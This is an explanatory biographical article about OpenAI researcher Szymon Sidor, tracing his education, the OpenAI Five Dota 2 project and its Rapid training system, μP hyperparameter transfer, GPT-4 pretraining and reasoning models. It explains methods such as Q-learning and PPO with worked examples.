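# Szymon Sidor: education, career and work at OpenAI

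## Who is Szymon Sidor, and how did he come to OpenAI?

Szymon Sidor is a Polish computer scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and one of a few researchers there with the title of Technical Fellow. He joined around 2017 and worked on OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. He later worked on the language model GPT-4 and on models that work through a problem before they answer. He did much of this work with Jakub Pachocki, who went to the same high school and is now OpenAI's chief scientist.

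Most public information about Sidor's early years comes from Sidor himself. In the summer of 2025, he and Pachocki gave two long podcast interviews together, *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025) and OpenAI's own *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025). Both circulate as machine-made transcripts that misspell Polish names. University and olympiad archives confirm parts of his account and correct a few details.

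### The ideas behind his work

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. At first the weights are random, and so is the output. During training, the computer compares the output for each example with the right answer and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Deep learning means doing this with many layers and a lot of data.

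Reinforcement learning trains a program without giving it the right answers. In each situation, or *state*, the program chooses an *action*, which leads to a new state and sometimes to a numerical *reward*. In a table tennis video game, the state could be the positions of the ball and the bats, the actions could be moving the bat up or down, and the reward could be 1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. The program's *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training uses trial and error to shift the policy towards actions that earn more reward, which is difficult because a reward often comes long after the action that earned it.

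Q-learning deals with the delay by learning a score for every pair of state and action. The score Q(s, a) estimates all the reward that the program will collect from now on if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as it can afterwards. Once the scores are accurate the policy is simple: take the action with the highest one. To learn them, the program makes a move and then compares its old score with a better-informed target:

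r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The program moves the old score part of the way towards the target. Over many games, the value of winning a point spreads back to the moves that set it up.

In a very small game, a table can hold all the scores. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a score for each action, so it can estimate scores even for states that did not appear in training. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the method famous with its Deep Q-Network, which learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels.

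OpenAI exists to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Definitions of AGI vary and have changed over time. In the OpenAI podcast, Pachocki recalled that a few years earlier, natural conversation, mathematical problem-solving and research had all seemed close together. They have since turned out to be quite separate abilities.

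### Gdynia and Cambridge

Sidor and Pachocki both attended the Third High School in Gdynia, a port on Poland's Baltic coast. The computer science teacher there was Ryszard Szubartowski. The two 2025 transcripts give him different wrong surnames, and one places the school in Gdansk, the larger city nearby. Pachocki talks about his time with "Professor Szubartowski" in a Polish interview, *Wewnętrzny monolog naszych maszyn! Moja droga* (2025) (Polish pupils address high school teachers as professor). The national programming olympiad's anniversary brochure, Olimpiada Informatyczna's *30 lat Olimpiady Informatycznej*, lists Pachocki as a pupil of the school and Szubartowski of Gdynia among the teachers the olympiad honoured in 2022. The evidence for Sidor is his own statement that he and Pachocki went to the same school, plus a line in a profile on the recruitment site Weekday.

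The school was an unusual place to learn programming, and its pupils won or shared first place in six of the first twenty national olympiads. Pachocki says Szubartowski would show pupils something interesting and then give them a lot of freedom to pursue it. Sidor remembers learning material well beyond the normal curriculum, such as matrices and graph theory (the mathematics of networks).

Sidor thinks he first met Pachocki at a camp for pupils talented in computer science. Pachocki estimated that the camps took up about two months of every year, with four lasting a week each and one in the summer lasting a month. The olympiad runs similar summer camps for its finalists, but neither man said whether he meant those.

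Sidor's own contest results are harder to establish. The olympiad's brochure lists every Polish medallist from 1990 to 2022 at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the world championship for school pupils. It includes Pachocki, who won silver in 2009, but not Sidor. It doesn't list the 2,443 national finalists, so Sidor may have been one of them. He clearly did compete in programming contests. In the OpenAI podcast, he called skill in them "very hard earned for me personally" and added that this was even more true of Pachocki.

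He went from Gdynia to the University of Cambridge. The Org's career profile, *Szymon Sidor*, lists his degree as a BA in computer science. IDEAS NCBR (2023), the Polish research institute that hosted him in Warsaw in May 2023, describes him as a graduate of Cambridge and MIT. He was not drawn to AI at Cambridge. In a Polish interview from around the time of that visit, he recalled seeing "not much hope there", though this wording comes from TubeGraph, which offers only a machine-made summary of the interview.

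### Robotics at MIT

In Sidor's self-deprecating account, he watched the first *Iron Man* film, decided to try robotics and applied to American universities. All of them except MIT rejected him. He suspects that MIT took him because it did not have an English exam, and says his English was terrible. He is probably exaggerating about his English, since he was coming from Cambridge.

At MIT he worked with Brian Williams in the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In *Time Resource Networks*, a paper from those years, Sidor, Yu and colleagues (2016) studied how to schedule tasks that share a limited supply of power. In their example, a house has a 150-watt generator, and the owner comes home within a few minutes of five o'clock. A two-hour wash at 130 watts has to finish before the owner returns. Dinner, which takes half an hour at 100 watts, has to be ready within 15 minutes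 of the owner's return, and lights that draw 80 watts have to be on from before sunset until midnight. Washing and cooking together would need 230 watts, so they cannot overlap. Cooking with the lights on would also overload the generator.

The paper proves that whether the tasks ever exceed the power supply depends only on the order in which they start and stop, not on the exact times. The program can therefore search through possible orders, discard those that overload the generator and pass the rest to an existing method for scheduling uncertain times. For the house, it found a schedule with a 99.7% probability of meeting every demand, above the 98% the owner had asked for. In the benchmarks, it was also much faster than a standard formulation of the problem running on commercial software.

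Robotics disappointed Sidor, and he thought about dropping out. An engineering problem kept him there, he said in *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor*. A friend was very keen on deep learning, and Sidor noticed that one could divide the training data among many machines and train on all of them at once. He began to read papers, then wrote his own version of the Deep Q-Network and was surprised that something like it could work at all. He also liked that reinforcement learning was so general, since states, actions and rewards can describe almost any task. TubeGraph's summary of the earlier Polish interview gives the same sequence of events, including the friend and the interest in spreading the work over several computers.

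### The master's thesis

His thesis grew out of this new interest. In *Reinforcement learning with natural language signals*, Sidor (2016) set out to make written language part of the state. Sentences vary in length, but the part of a network that scores actions takes a fixed number of inputs. Sidor therefore used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of neural network that processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running list of numbers as its memory. After the last word, that memory serves as a summary of the whole text. A second part of the network turns the summary into one score for each possible action, and deep Q-learning trains the two parts together. Other researchers had already combined an LSTM with Q-learning in much the same way to play text-based adventure games.

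His first test was sentence unshuffling, in which the program receives the words of a sentence in a jumbled order and has to put them back in order. In an invented example, the words are *barked dog the*, each action chooses the next word, and the only reward is 1 for a correct finished sentence.

1. The LSTM reads the three words, along with the fact that the answer is still empty. From its memory the network computes scores of, say, 0.1 for *barked*, 0.2 for *dog* and 0.8 for *the*. The program chooses *the*.
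2. The state is now different, since the answer begins with *the* and two words are left. The LSTM reads everything again, and the new scores are 0.3 for *barked* and 0.9 for *dog*. The program chooses *dog*.
3. Only *barked* remains. The sentence is complete and correct, and the reward of 1 arrives.

Training then adjusts the scores. Choosing *the* brought no reward itself, but it led to a state whose best score was 0.9, so its score moves up from 0.8 towards 0.9 (leaving out γ). The score for *dog* moves up in the same way as the final step becomes a reliable source of reward. If the program had chosen *barked* in the second step, the sentence would have been wrong, and the score for *barked* would have moved down towards zero.

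In the thesis, Sidor calls this way of reaching an answer through several actions multi-stage reasoning. He compared it with a sequence-to-sequence model, a common design at the time for tasks like translation, in which one network processes the whole input and another produces the answer word by word. His method was 5% more accurate and needed a third as many examples before its performance settled. The abstract doesn't give the two accuracies, so 5% could mean percentage points or a relative improvement. Unshuffling is also a small puzzle with a clear right answer, very different from the translation and dialogue covered in his background chapters.

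In the second experiment, Sidor returned to robotics and gave the network an agent's sensor readings and a written command. To set the system up for a new type of task, a person had to supply only example commands and a rule for calculating the reward. The agent had to learn four types of manipulation task, and it performed two almost perfectly and the other two well.

Language software was crude in those years. In *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead*, Sidor recalled working in about 2015 on a program that sorted sentences into positive and negative. When Pachocki tried it, the program got "this movie is bad" and "this movie is good" right, but it classified "this movie is not bad" as negative. Sidor did not say where he was working at the time. He may have been at MetaMind, a deep learning start-up where The Org lists him as a research intern. The same profile also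 lists a software engineering internship at Dropbox, the file-storage company, and Weekday adds Google and the chat program Zulip without further detail.

Sidor's MIT degree is a Master of Science (S.M.) in electrical engineering and computer science, with Williams as adviser, according to the university's catalogue entry for Sidor (2016). Some articles credit him with a PhD, and The Org correctly lists a master's but gives the subject as mechatronics. The host of *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* said that Sidor had gone to MIT to begin a PhD programme and realised that it was not for him, and later referred to "your PhD". The host had not known Sidor in those years, but Sidor was present and did not correct either remark. He most likely enrolled for a doctorate and left with the master's, which probably explains the confusion.

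### DeepMind, Vicarious and OpenAI

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Chess computers such as Deep Blue had won largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves, but Go has far too many possible moves for that, so AlphaGo used neural networks to guide its search. Pachocki, then a theorist, had expected real machine reasoning to take a very long time, and AlphaGo's win made him reconsider. Sidor was already leaning toward AI, and he says that after AlphaGo he knew he wanted to work on it.

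Sidor wanted to join DeepMind, but the company turned him down after he could not answer his interviewers' theoretical questions about machine learning. He then worked briefly as a research engineer at Vicarious, an AI start-up that no longer exists. A bibliography of his papers, *Szymon Sidor*, includes one from this period, *Schema Networks*, which appeared in 2017 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. Its subtitle includes the term "zero-shot transfer", which means that a system copes with a new situation without any training on it. *Schema Networks* uses a model of cause and effect in a simple physical world to do this. This approach differs from deep Q-learning, in which the network learns which actions lead to rewards without needing an explicit model of why.

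By then Sidor wanted to join OpenAI as quickly as he could. The laboratory was barely more than a year old, and it appealed to him partly because it had serious funding and partly because people he respected were going there. He was talking with Pachocki, and he knew that Filip Wolski also planned to go. Wolski came from the same school in Gdynia and had won four gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, finishing first in 2006. Marcin Andrychowicz, a three-time gold medallist from Warsaw, was another of the Poles who drew Pachocki there. In *Wewnętrzny monolog naszych maszyn! Moja droga*, Pachocki said that Wojciech Zaremba, a Polish co-founder of OpenAI, had been writing to him for some time, and that he thought Zaremba's plan was simply to recruit people who had done well in programming contests. Sidor also helped persuade Pachocki, perhaps without meaning to, by giving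 him one of his first practical experiences with deep learning when the two met to catch up.

Sidor joined OpenAI sometime between late 2016 and mid-2017. His thesis entered MIT's archive in July 2016. The podcast host said Sidor arrived slightly before Pachocki, and neither guest objected. Science in Poland dates Pachocki's arrival to 2017, and Pachocki remembers joining half a year after finishing his doctorate in 2016. Sidor appeared as an OpenAI research scientist on Y Combinator's podcast *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, dated 8 November 2017.

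Sidor joined OpenAI because he wanted to work with the newest technology, not because of its stated purpose. Building AGI "sounded honestly a little bit BS to me initially", he said in 2025. He did not believe that AGI would come soon, though he says his view has changed a great deal since. He also recalled an early staff outing to SpaceX. After SpaceX employees were told not to vote, someone on stage, probably Elon Musk, asked everyone who expected AGI within five years to raise a hand. Sidor and Pachocki looked at each other and smirked. Sidor thought nobody there had any idea of the real timeline, so letting SpaceX employees vote would hardly have made the result less reliable.

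## What did he work on in OpenAI's reinforcement learning years?

Sidor's first blog post for OpenAI was about bugs. He recalled in *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* that it dealt with features that had disappeared because of colour processing. This fits a post that OpenAI (2017) published on 24 May to announce Baselines, a free collection of reinforcement learning programs. The first release contained the Deep Q-Network, which Sidor had already rebuilt at MIT, and three variants of it. Sidor is one of nine people named on the code, *OpenAI Baselines* by Dhariwal, Hesse and colleagues (2017).

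In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and shoots at fish. To save computation, the team's program converted each colour picture to greyscale, using a fixed weighted sum of the red, green and blue in every pixel. The weight for green was wrong, so the fish vanished into the background. The program kept running but played badly, and the team found the cause when they looked at the processed pictures.

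Bugs like this stay hidden because a network still learns from whatever input it gets. Without the fish, it can still work out that some positions of the submarine lead to more points than others, so its score rises over time. A researcher who sees the score rise can't tell how much higher it would be without the bug. Pachocki quoted Sidor as saying that networks "really want to learn". OpenAI checked ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms and found that six had subtle bugs, the worst of which inflated the reported scores.

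One trap came from a sentence in DeepMind's paper on the Deep Q-Network, which advised programmers to clip the error to between −1 and 1. The error is the gap between the network's old score for an action and the better-informed target. Some programmers misread this and capped the quantity that training tries to reduce. Above the cap that quantity is flat, so a small change in the weights doesn't change it, and the network learns nothing from its largest mistakes. The correct reading is to cap the size of the correction, so that a large mistake still leads to a limited correction.

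### Noise in the weights

Sidor also contributed to research papers in 2017. Two of them were about the same unusual idea, finding better behaviour by adding random noise to a network's weights instead of its actions.

In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used the noise to replace ordinary training. Each machine alters the weights slightly at random, plays a whole game with the altered network and notes the score. The weights then shift towards the alterations that scored well. Machines that train a network together normally have to exchange a correction for every weight. Here each machine can regenerate the others' random noise, so it only has to send its score. This suited Sidor's old interest in spreading training over many computers. A simulated humanoid took about 11 hours to learn to walk on one 18-core machine,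 and ten minutes on 1,440 cores. But the method needed 3 to 10 times as much data as a leading alternative to match it on most Atari games. The paper came out in March 2017 and lists OpenAI as Sidor's affiliation, so he had joined by then.

In June, Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) combined the noise with standard methods such as deep Q-learning in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*. A program has to try unfamiliar actions to find out whether they work. The usual way is to take a random action now and then, which makes its behaviour jittery. If the noise is instead added to the weights at the start of a game and stays fixed, the program tries something new but takes the same action whenever it meets the same situation. In one test, a simulated two-legged runner had to move forward. With other kinds of noise, it ended up flipping onto its back and wriggling along. With noise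 in the weights, it started the same way but soon found a better way to move. The method still failed on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are extremely rare.

### The Dota 2 project

OpenAI started its Dota 2 project shortly before Pachocki arrived. On Pachocki's first day, co-founder Ilya Sutskever asked him whether he would like to work on it. Sidor worked on it too, and says he had to play the game for about 500 hours before he could understand what was going on.

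OpenAI put much of its effort in those years into inventing new reinforcement learning algorithms. Pachocki and Sidor instead built software to run an existing algorithm on more and more machines. Pachocki says they did not expect this to work very well and wanted to find the point where the method failed, understand why and then rethink their approach. "It didn't fail", he said, and the project turned into two years of scaling up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tells the same story on his blog and adds that the conventional view at the time was that reinforcement learning did not scale. Both men were describing their own company's success years later, but their account of the plan is consistent with what the team wrote about the project.

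The pair had good reason to expect a barrier. In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base in one corner of a map and try to destroy the other team's. Each player controls one character, or *hero*. A game lasts about 45 minutes and OpenAI Five acted seven to eight times a second, so a game took roughly 20,000 steps, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. A bad decision may lose the game half an hour later, and training has to link the loss to that decision. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so it must guess what its opponents are doing elsewhere. The project's main paper, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), puts the number of available actions at 8,000 to 80,000 at a typical step, against about 35 in chess and 250 in Go.

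OpenAI Five's network was mostly a very large LSTM, the type of network Sidor had used for sentences in his thesis. The whole network had about 159 million parameters. The LSTM's memory let it use information about things no longer in view. Five copies of the network each controlled one hero.

### Self-play and PPO

OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself. The advantage of self-play is that the opponent is always about as good as the learner, so the task gets harder as the program improves. Sidor and Pachocki had also studied self-play in a simpler setting. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, October 2017) trained simulated bodies to compete in games such as sumo wrestling. One sumo wrestler could then stay on its feet in wind, though it had not encountered wind in training. In the weakest wind it lasted 372 steps on average before it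 fell or left the ring, while a body that had only learned to walk lasted 179.

Self-play can also go wrong. When Bansal and colleagues always trained each agent against the newest version of its opponent, one side often pulled ahead early and the other never caught up. Mixing in older versions worked better. OpenAI Five similarly played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past versions.

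Wins are rare, which makes them hard to learn from, so the Dota team also gave small rewards for things like collecting resources, and subtracted the other side's rewards. It trained the system on these rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. Filip Wolski, from Sidor's old school, was one of PPO's five inventors, but Sidor was not. The team had also considered Q-learning and evolution strategies, both of which Sidor knew first-hand, but PPO was the first method to make any progress.

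PPO's network gives each action a probability instead of a score as in Q-learning. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the rest. The network also predicts how much reward is still to come, which sets the expectation. The *advantage*, A, estimates how much better or worse the outcome of an action was than this prediction.

The danger lies in changing too much at once. An action may have gone well by luck, and a big adjustment after one batch of games can ruin a policy that was working. PPO therefore maximises the average of this quantity, its clipped objective:

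min( ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The ratio is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Clipping replaces a ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2, so the range ran from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a hero retreats, an action that had a 10% probability, and it goes well, with A = 2. If training raises the probability to 12%, the ratio is 1.2 and the objective rises from 2 to 2.4. At 20% the ratio would be 2, but clipping holds the objective at 2.4, so raising the probability past 12% gains nothing. If the retreat goes badly, with A = −2, lowering the probability to 8% improves the objective from −2 to −1.6, and lowering it further gains nothing. The "min" matters when the probability moves the wrong way. If the probability of the bad retreat rose to 15%, the clipped value would be −2.4 and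 the unclipped value −3. The formula takes the lower value, so bringing the probability back down would still improve the objective.

Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where random behaviour scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The method averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2. Without any limit, it averaged −0.39, mainly because it scored very badly on one task.

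### Rapid

PPO needs a constant supply of new games, and Dota 2 is slow to run. Rapid, the software that Pachocki and Sidor started, divided the work among different types of machines. The numbers below are for OpenAI Five and varied during training.

1. Between 80,000 and 172,800 ordinary processors (CPUs) ran the games, at about half the normal speed, because that allowed more than twice as many games at once.
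2. The processors sent each hero's view of the game to a pool of 500 to 1,440 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that are good at the arithmetic of neural networks. These ran the current policy for about 60 requests at a time and sent back actions.
3. After every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, the game machines passed their records to another 480 to 1,536 GPUs, the optimizers. Each optimizer worked out how its share of the data should change the weights. The system then averaged the answers and made the same change on all of them.
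4. After 32 such changes, the optimizers published the new weights to a central store, and the GPUs that chose the actions fetched them from there.

Each update to the weights used a batch of one to three million time steps. Batches of this size shortened training but required more data overall. In a smaller test, early in training, using a batch eight times as large made it about 2.5 times as fast to reach a given level of skill.

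Learning depended heavily on fresh data. In an early design, the machines sent data only after finishing a whole game, by which time the policy had been updated thousands of times. Updates based on such old games were often useless or even harmful. Berner and colleagues later delayed the data on purpose to measure the effect, and found that a lag of about eight published versions of the policy, only a few minutes in a run of many months, slowed learning significantly. Using each piece of data two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning. Much of the work of "naive" scaling went into problems like these.

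Long games were less of an obstacle than they had seemed. PPO, like Q-learning, uses a discount γ, which sets how far ahead rewards count. When the team took an already skilled version and extended this horizon from three minutes to between six and twelve, that version won more often, so PPO could evidently learn from consequences many minutes away.

Training took 180 days, spread over the ten months from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. By the match against the world champions, it had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, or around 7 × 10²² calculations. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day. The total counts only the optimizers, which made up roughly 30% of the cost.

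Valve, the company behind Dota 2, kept updating the game during those months, and the team kept changing the network. Starting again each time would have taken far too long, so they developed a way to keep training the existing network through these changes, which they called surgery. When they widened a layer, for instance, they set the connections from the new units to the next layer to zero. The larger network then played exactly as before, and training could gradually put the new units to use. They performed surgery more than twenty times, and one new version of the game arrived eight days before the championship match. Much of the computing in this first run went into finding out what to build. Afterwards they trained a second system from scratch on the final design. It used about a fifth of the computing and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

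### The matches and the limits on the game

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost two of three games to Team Secret, a professional team, and then both of its games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. It won all its major matches after that. On 13 April 2019, it beat Team OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, in games lasting 38 and 21 minutes.

A few days later OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five. In four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, often because they were losing, and OpenAI counted these as wins. Without them the record would be 4,075 wins and 42 defeats, which is still 99%. Twenty-nine teams won at least once. The public games are better evidence of all-round skill than the two games against OG, because thousands of people could look for a weakness.

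All of this took place in a reduced version of Dota 2. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five supported only 17. This version also left out items that let a player control several units at once, since those would have made the program more complicated. Humans who had mastered the whole game could not use much of what they knew. Hand-written rules, rather than training, set the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, and controlled the courier that carries items to them.

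The program also took in the game differently from a person. At every step it received about 16,000 numbers covering everything visible to its team, while a human has to click around the map to see it all. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, close to the typical human time of about 250. Berner and colleagues do not think these differences gave it a significant advantage. The narrower choice of heroes is a more serious limit on what the victory proved.

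### Sidor's share in it

The best evidence of Sidor's role is the statement of contributions in the Dota paper, which lists its 25 authors alphabetically. Under one heading, the team names only Pachocki and Sidor, crediting them with setting the research direction "throughout the project" and developing the first version of Rapid to show the early benefits of large-scale computing in reinforcement learning. Some career directories call Sidor the lead of Rapid.

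The statement supports Pachocki and Altman's account, and it came from the whole team well before either of them gave that account. It does not list Sidor as the sole lead of Rapid, and it credits a larger group, including him, with expanding the tools for large-scale training. Sidor is also listed among the developers of the earlier program for one-on-one games and among the fourteen people who developed and trained OpenAI Five. Others got the team started, wrote the paper and ran the second system. Sidor's part was central, but the record does not show which work was his and which was Pachocki's.

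### The robot hand

Through Rapid, Sidor also returned to robotics, which had disappointed him at MIT. He is one of 16 authors, again listed alphabetically, of *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, August 2018). The team taught a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block in its palm to a required orientation. Each time the hand succeeded, it got a new target, until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 turns. The team used the same PPO software as OpenAI Five "without any modifications". Sidor is most likely named on the paper for his work on Rapid, though he may have done more.

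A real hand is too slow and fragile for millions of attempts, so all the training took place in a simulator. No simulator matches reality exactly, and a policy that relies on its particular errors will fail on a real robot. The team therefore varied the simulated world from one attempt to the next, changing the weight of the block, the friction, the strength of the motors and even gravity. Rapid used 384 machines to generate attempts and produced about two years of simulated experience an hour. Learning to cope with the variation took around 100 years of experience, or 50 hours of real time, compared with three years of experience in a simulator that didn't vary.

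The extra training was essential. In ten trials on the real hand, the policy managed a median of 13 turns in a row, compared with zero for a policy trained in the unvarying simulator. Its results were very uneven: one trial ended after a single turn and another reached the limit of 50. It also performed well below its median of 50 in simulation. A motion-capture system tracked the block in these real-hand trials. With ordinary cameras, the median was 11.5.

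The policy's LSTM memory also helped, perhaps because it let the hand adapt to the particular block and conditions. After the hand had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the memory's contents were enough to tell in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Without a memory, the median on the real hand fell from 13 to about three.

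## What part did he have in GPT-4 and the reasoning models?

After Dota 2, Sidor and Pachocki turned to language models. Much of their work was on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

The training software cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the text were *the submarine dived under the* and the next token were *ice*, a network that gave *ice* a probability of 20% would have an error, or *loss*, of −ln(0.2), about 1.6. Training adjusts the weights to raise this probability, and at 50% the loss would be about 0.7. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it.

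Predicting text well turned out to require some grasp of meaning. In *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor*, Pachocki singled out an early network that Sutskever and two colleagues trained on a large collection of reviews. It learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones without being taught the difference. Sidor had worked directly on the same distinction in about 2015, with the program that misclassified "this movie is not bad".

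### Spikes and batches

Sidor's favourite piece of work with Pachocki began with networks that would "spike randomly" during training. He presumably meant spikes in the loss, which normally falls fairly smoothly. A sudden jump can waste computing time or ruin a run. The two decided to find out why the spikes happened. According to the transcript, they looked at every "math model", which is probably a mishearing of "matmul", short for matrix multiplication. A layer uses this operation to multiply its inputs by its weights, so checking each one would show where the numbers first went wrong. Sidor said they came to understand the cause, but he didn't say what it was.

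The pair also described a problem with the training data. A network learns from a *batch* of examples at a time. Each example gives an estimate of how the weights should change, and training applies the average. Averaging works best if the examples are independent. OpenAI's examples were not quite independent, because terabytes of text are hard to handle and engineers had taken shortcuts.

The cost of such a shortcut can be calculated. Suppose each estimate has variance σ², and any two of the B estimates in a batch have correlation r. The variance of their sum is made up of B variances of σ² and B(B − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by B² gives the variance of the average:

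(σ² / B) · (1 + (B − 1)r)

With independent examples, r is zero and only σ²/B remains. If a hypothetical batch of 1,000 examples had a correlation of 0.01, the second factor would be 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, so the correction's variance would be about 11 times what it would be with independent examples. The batch would be equivalent to only 91 independent examples. A bigger batch would hardly help, since 10,000 examples with the same correlation would be equivalent to 99.

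Sidor and Pachocki spent a few days designing a solution and a few more building it, and it improved learning modestly. The correlation in OpenAI's data was therefore probably much weaker than in this example. They were glad to have one less thing to worry about when a later experiment went wrong.

### Tuning a large model by means of a small one

Before training starts, researchers choose settings such as the *learning rate*, which controls how far the weights move at each correction. The network learns slowly if the rate is too low, and training breaks down if it is too high. Researchers usually find a good value by trying many, but training a very large model dozens of times is too expensive.

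*Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes a way around this, which is to tune a small model and carry its settings over to a large one. The paper's ten authors include Sidor and Pachocki, and an earlier version appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, according to the reference list of *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024).

Copying the settings is unreliable because the best learning rate changes with the network's width (the number of units in a layer). At first the weights are random, so the contributions a unit receives from the previous layer partly cancel out. Training then pushes many weights in a common direction, so their changes add up. A weight change that suits a layer of 256 units can be 16 times too strong for a layer of 4,096. But if the learning rate were lowered everywhere, the numbers that represent each word at the input would barely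 change, because they don't grow in this way.

The solution, the Maximal Update Parametrization (μP), came from earlier work by Greg Yang and Edward Hu, who also led this paper. It scales the starting weights and the learning rate separately for each type of layer, so that every part of the network changes at a similar speed whatever the network's width. Suppose the best learning rate for a network 256 units wide is 0.016 (an invented figure). In a network 4,096 units wide, trained with the method most language models use, the middle layers would get a learning rate of 0.001 and the input layer would keep 0.016.

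The main experiment used a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-4. The team searched for good settings on a model with about 40 million parameters, then used them to train the large one. The search took 7% as much compute as pre-training the large model once. The resulting model had a lower loss on unseen text (1.98) than a model trained with GPT-3's original settings (2.03). Its overall test results were comparable to those of a GPT-3 model twice its size, though not on every test. On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, it scored 73.5% against the larger model's 72.5% without worked examples, but 74.7% against 81.3% with a few.

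The transferred settings may not explain all of the improvement. The team discovered too late that the model trained for comparison used a different method of tracking word positions. They also had to train the new model with 32-bit numbers because of numerical problems, while the comparison models used 16-bit ones. They lacked the resources to repeat the comparison.

In a second experiment, the team tested the method on BERT, an older Google language model. They found settings using a model with 13 million parameters, then used them to train BERT's large version, which has 350 million. This improved on the published results for that version, and the whole search took about as much computing as training it once. Training broke down when the team copied settings across without μP. The method does not work well for settings meant to stop a network from memorising its training data.

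Sidor is the fourth listed author. The theory came from Yang and Hu, so he more likely contributed to the large experiments, but the order of names is not enough to confirm this.

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and kept its size, data and training method secret. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does describe one aim in some detail, which was to make training predictable. Shortly after the main run began, the team predicted its final loss from much smaller runs, using a formula:

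L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the amount of computing, and the smaller runs determine a, b and c. The loss can't fall below c, however much computing is used. Because b is negative, the rest of the loss shrinks as computing grows. If b were −0.1, for instance, every tenfold increase in computing would cut the loss above c by about a fifth. The smaller runs used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, but the prediction was accurate.

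The team also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing to predict how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems. Those predictions were mostly good, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group and the team had left out the 15 hardest problems. Other abilities remained hard to predict.

Five people who co-wrote *Tensor Programs V*, including Sidor and Pachocki, are listed in GPT-4's optimization and architecture group. Optimization here means the methods that adjust the weights during training. GPT-4 may therefore have used μP or something like it, but the technical report does not say so.

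The report's list of contributions gives 18 core contributors to pre-training and their roles. Sidor is listed as "Optimization vice lead", under Pachocki, who is "Overall lead, optimization lead". Sidor's name also appears under software for training on many machines, tests of the model's abilities, and "training run babysitting", which means monitoring a run and dealing with problems.

Altman later wrote that Pachocki and Sidor "led GPT-4 pretraining". But when GPT-4 came out, he singled out only Pachocki for the pre-training effort, Analytics India Magazine reported at the time. The list of contributions is better evidence because it dates from GPT-4's release and distinguishes between roles. It shows Sidor as second to Pachocki in one central area and active in several others, but not as joint leader of the whole effort.

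Sidor called GPT-4 "my personal AGI moment" in *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead*, because it sometimes said things that surprised him. At the time, though, he found ChatGPT only slightly more useful than Google. GPT-4 was also poor at competitive programming, which he had worked hard on at school. Its estimated rating on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, was 392, in the bottom 5%.

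### From imitating reasoning to learning it

A language model does better on hard problems if it writes out its intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project* explains why with a long word problem about apples. The model's training data probably contains 5 + 6 = 11 many times, but not the whole calculation. If the model writes down each result, it can use that result as input for the next step.

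A model that has only learned to predict text writes the steps a person would probably write. In *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor*, Pachocki argued that this may look like thinking but largely imitates someone else's. A neural network works differently from a human brain, so the steps a person would use may not suit it best. OpenAI wanted its models to develop their own steps.

Reinforcement learning makes this possible by rewarding the result. OpenAI has described its method only in outline, but an invented example shows the principle. Suppose a model makes four attempts at 17 × 24. Two reach the right answer, 408, and each get a reward of 1. The other two get 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantage, in the sense used for PPO, is 0.5 for each correct attempt and −0.5 for each wrong one. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less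 likely. If a correct attempt included a check, such as dividing 408 by 24, checking also becomes more likely.

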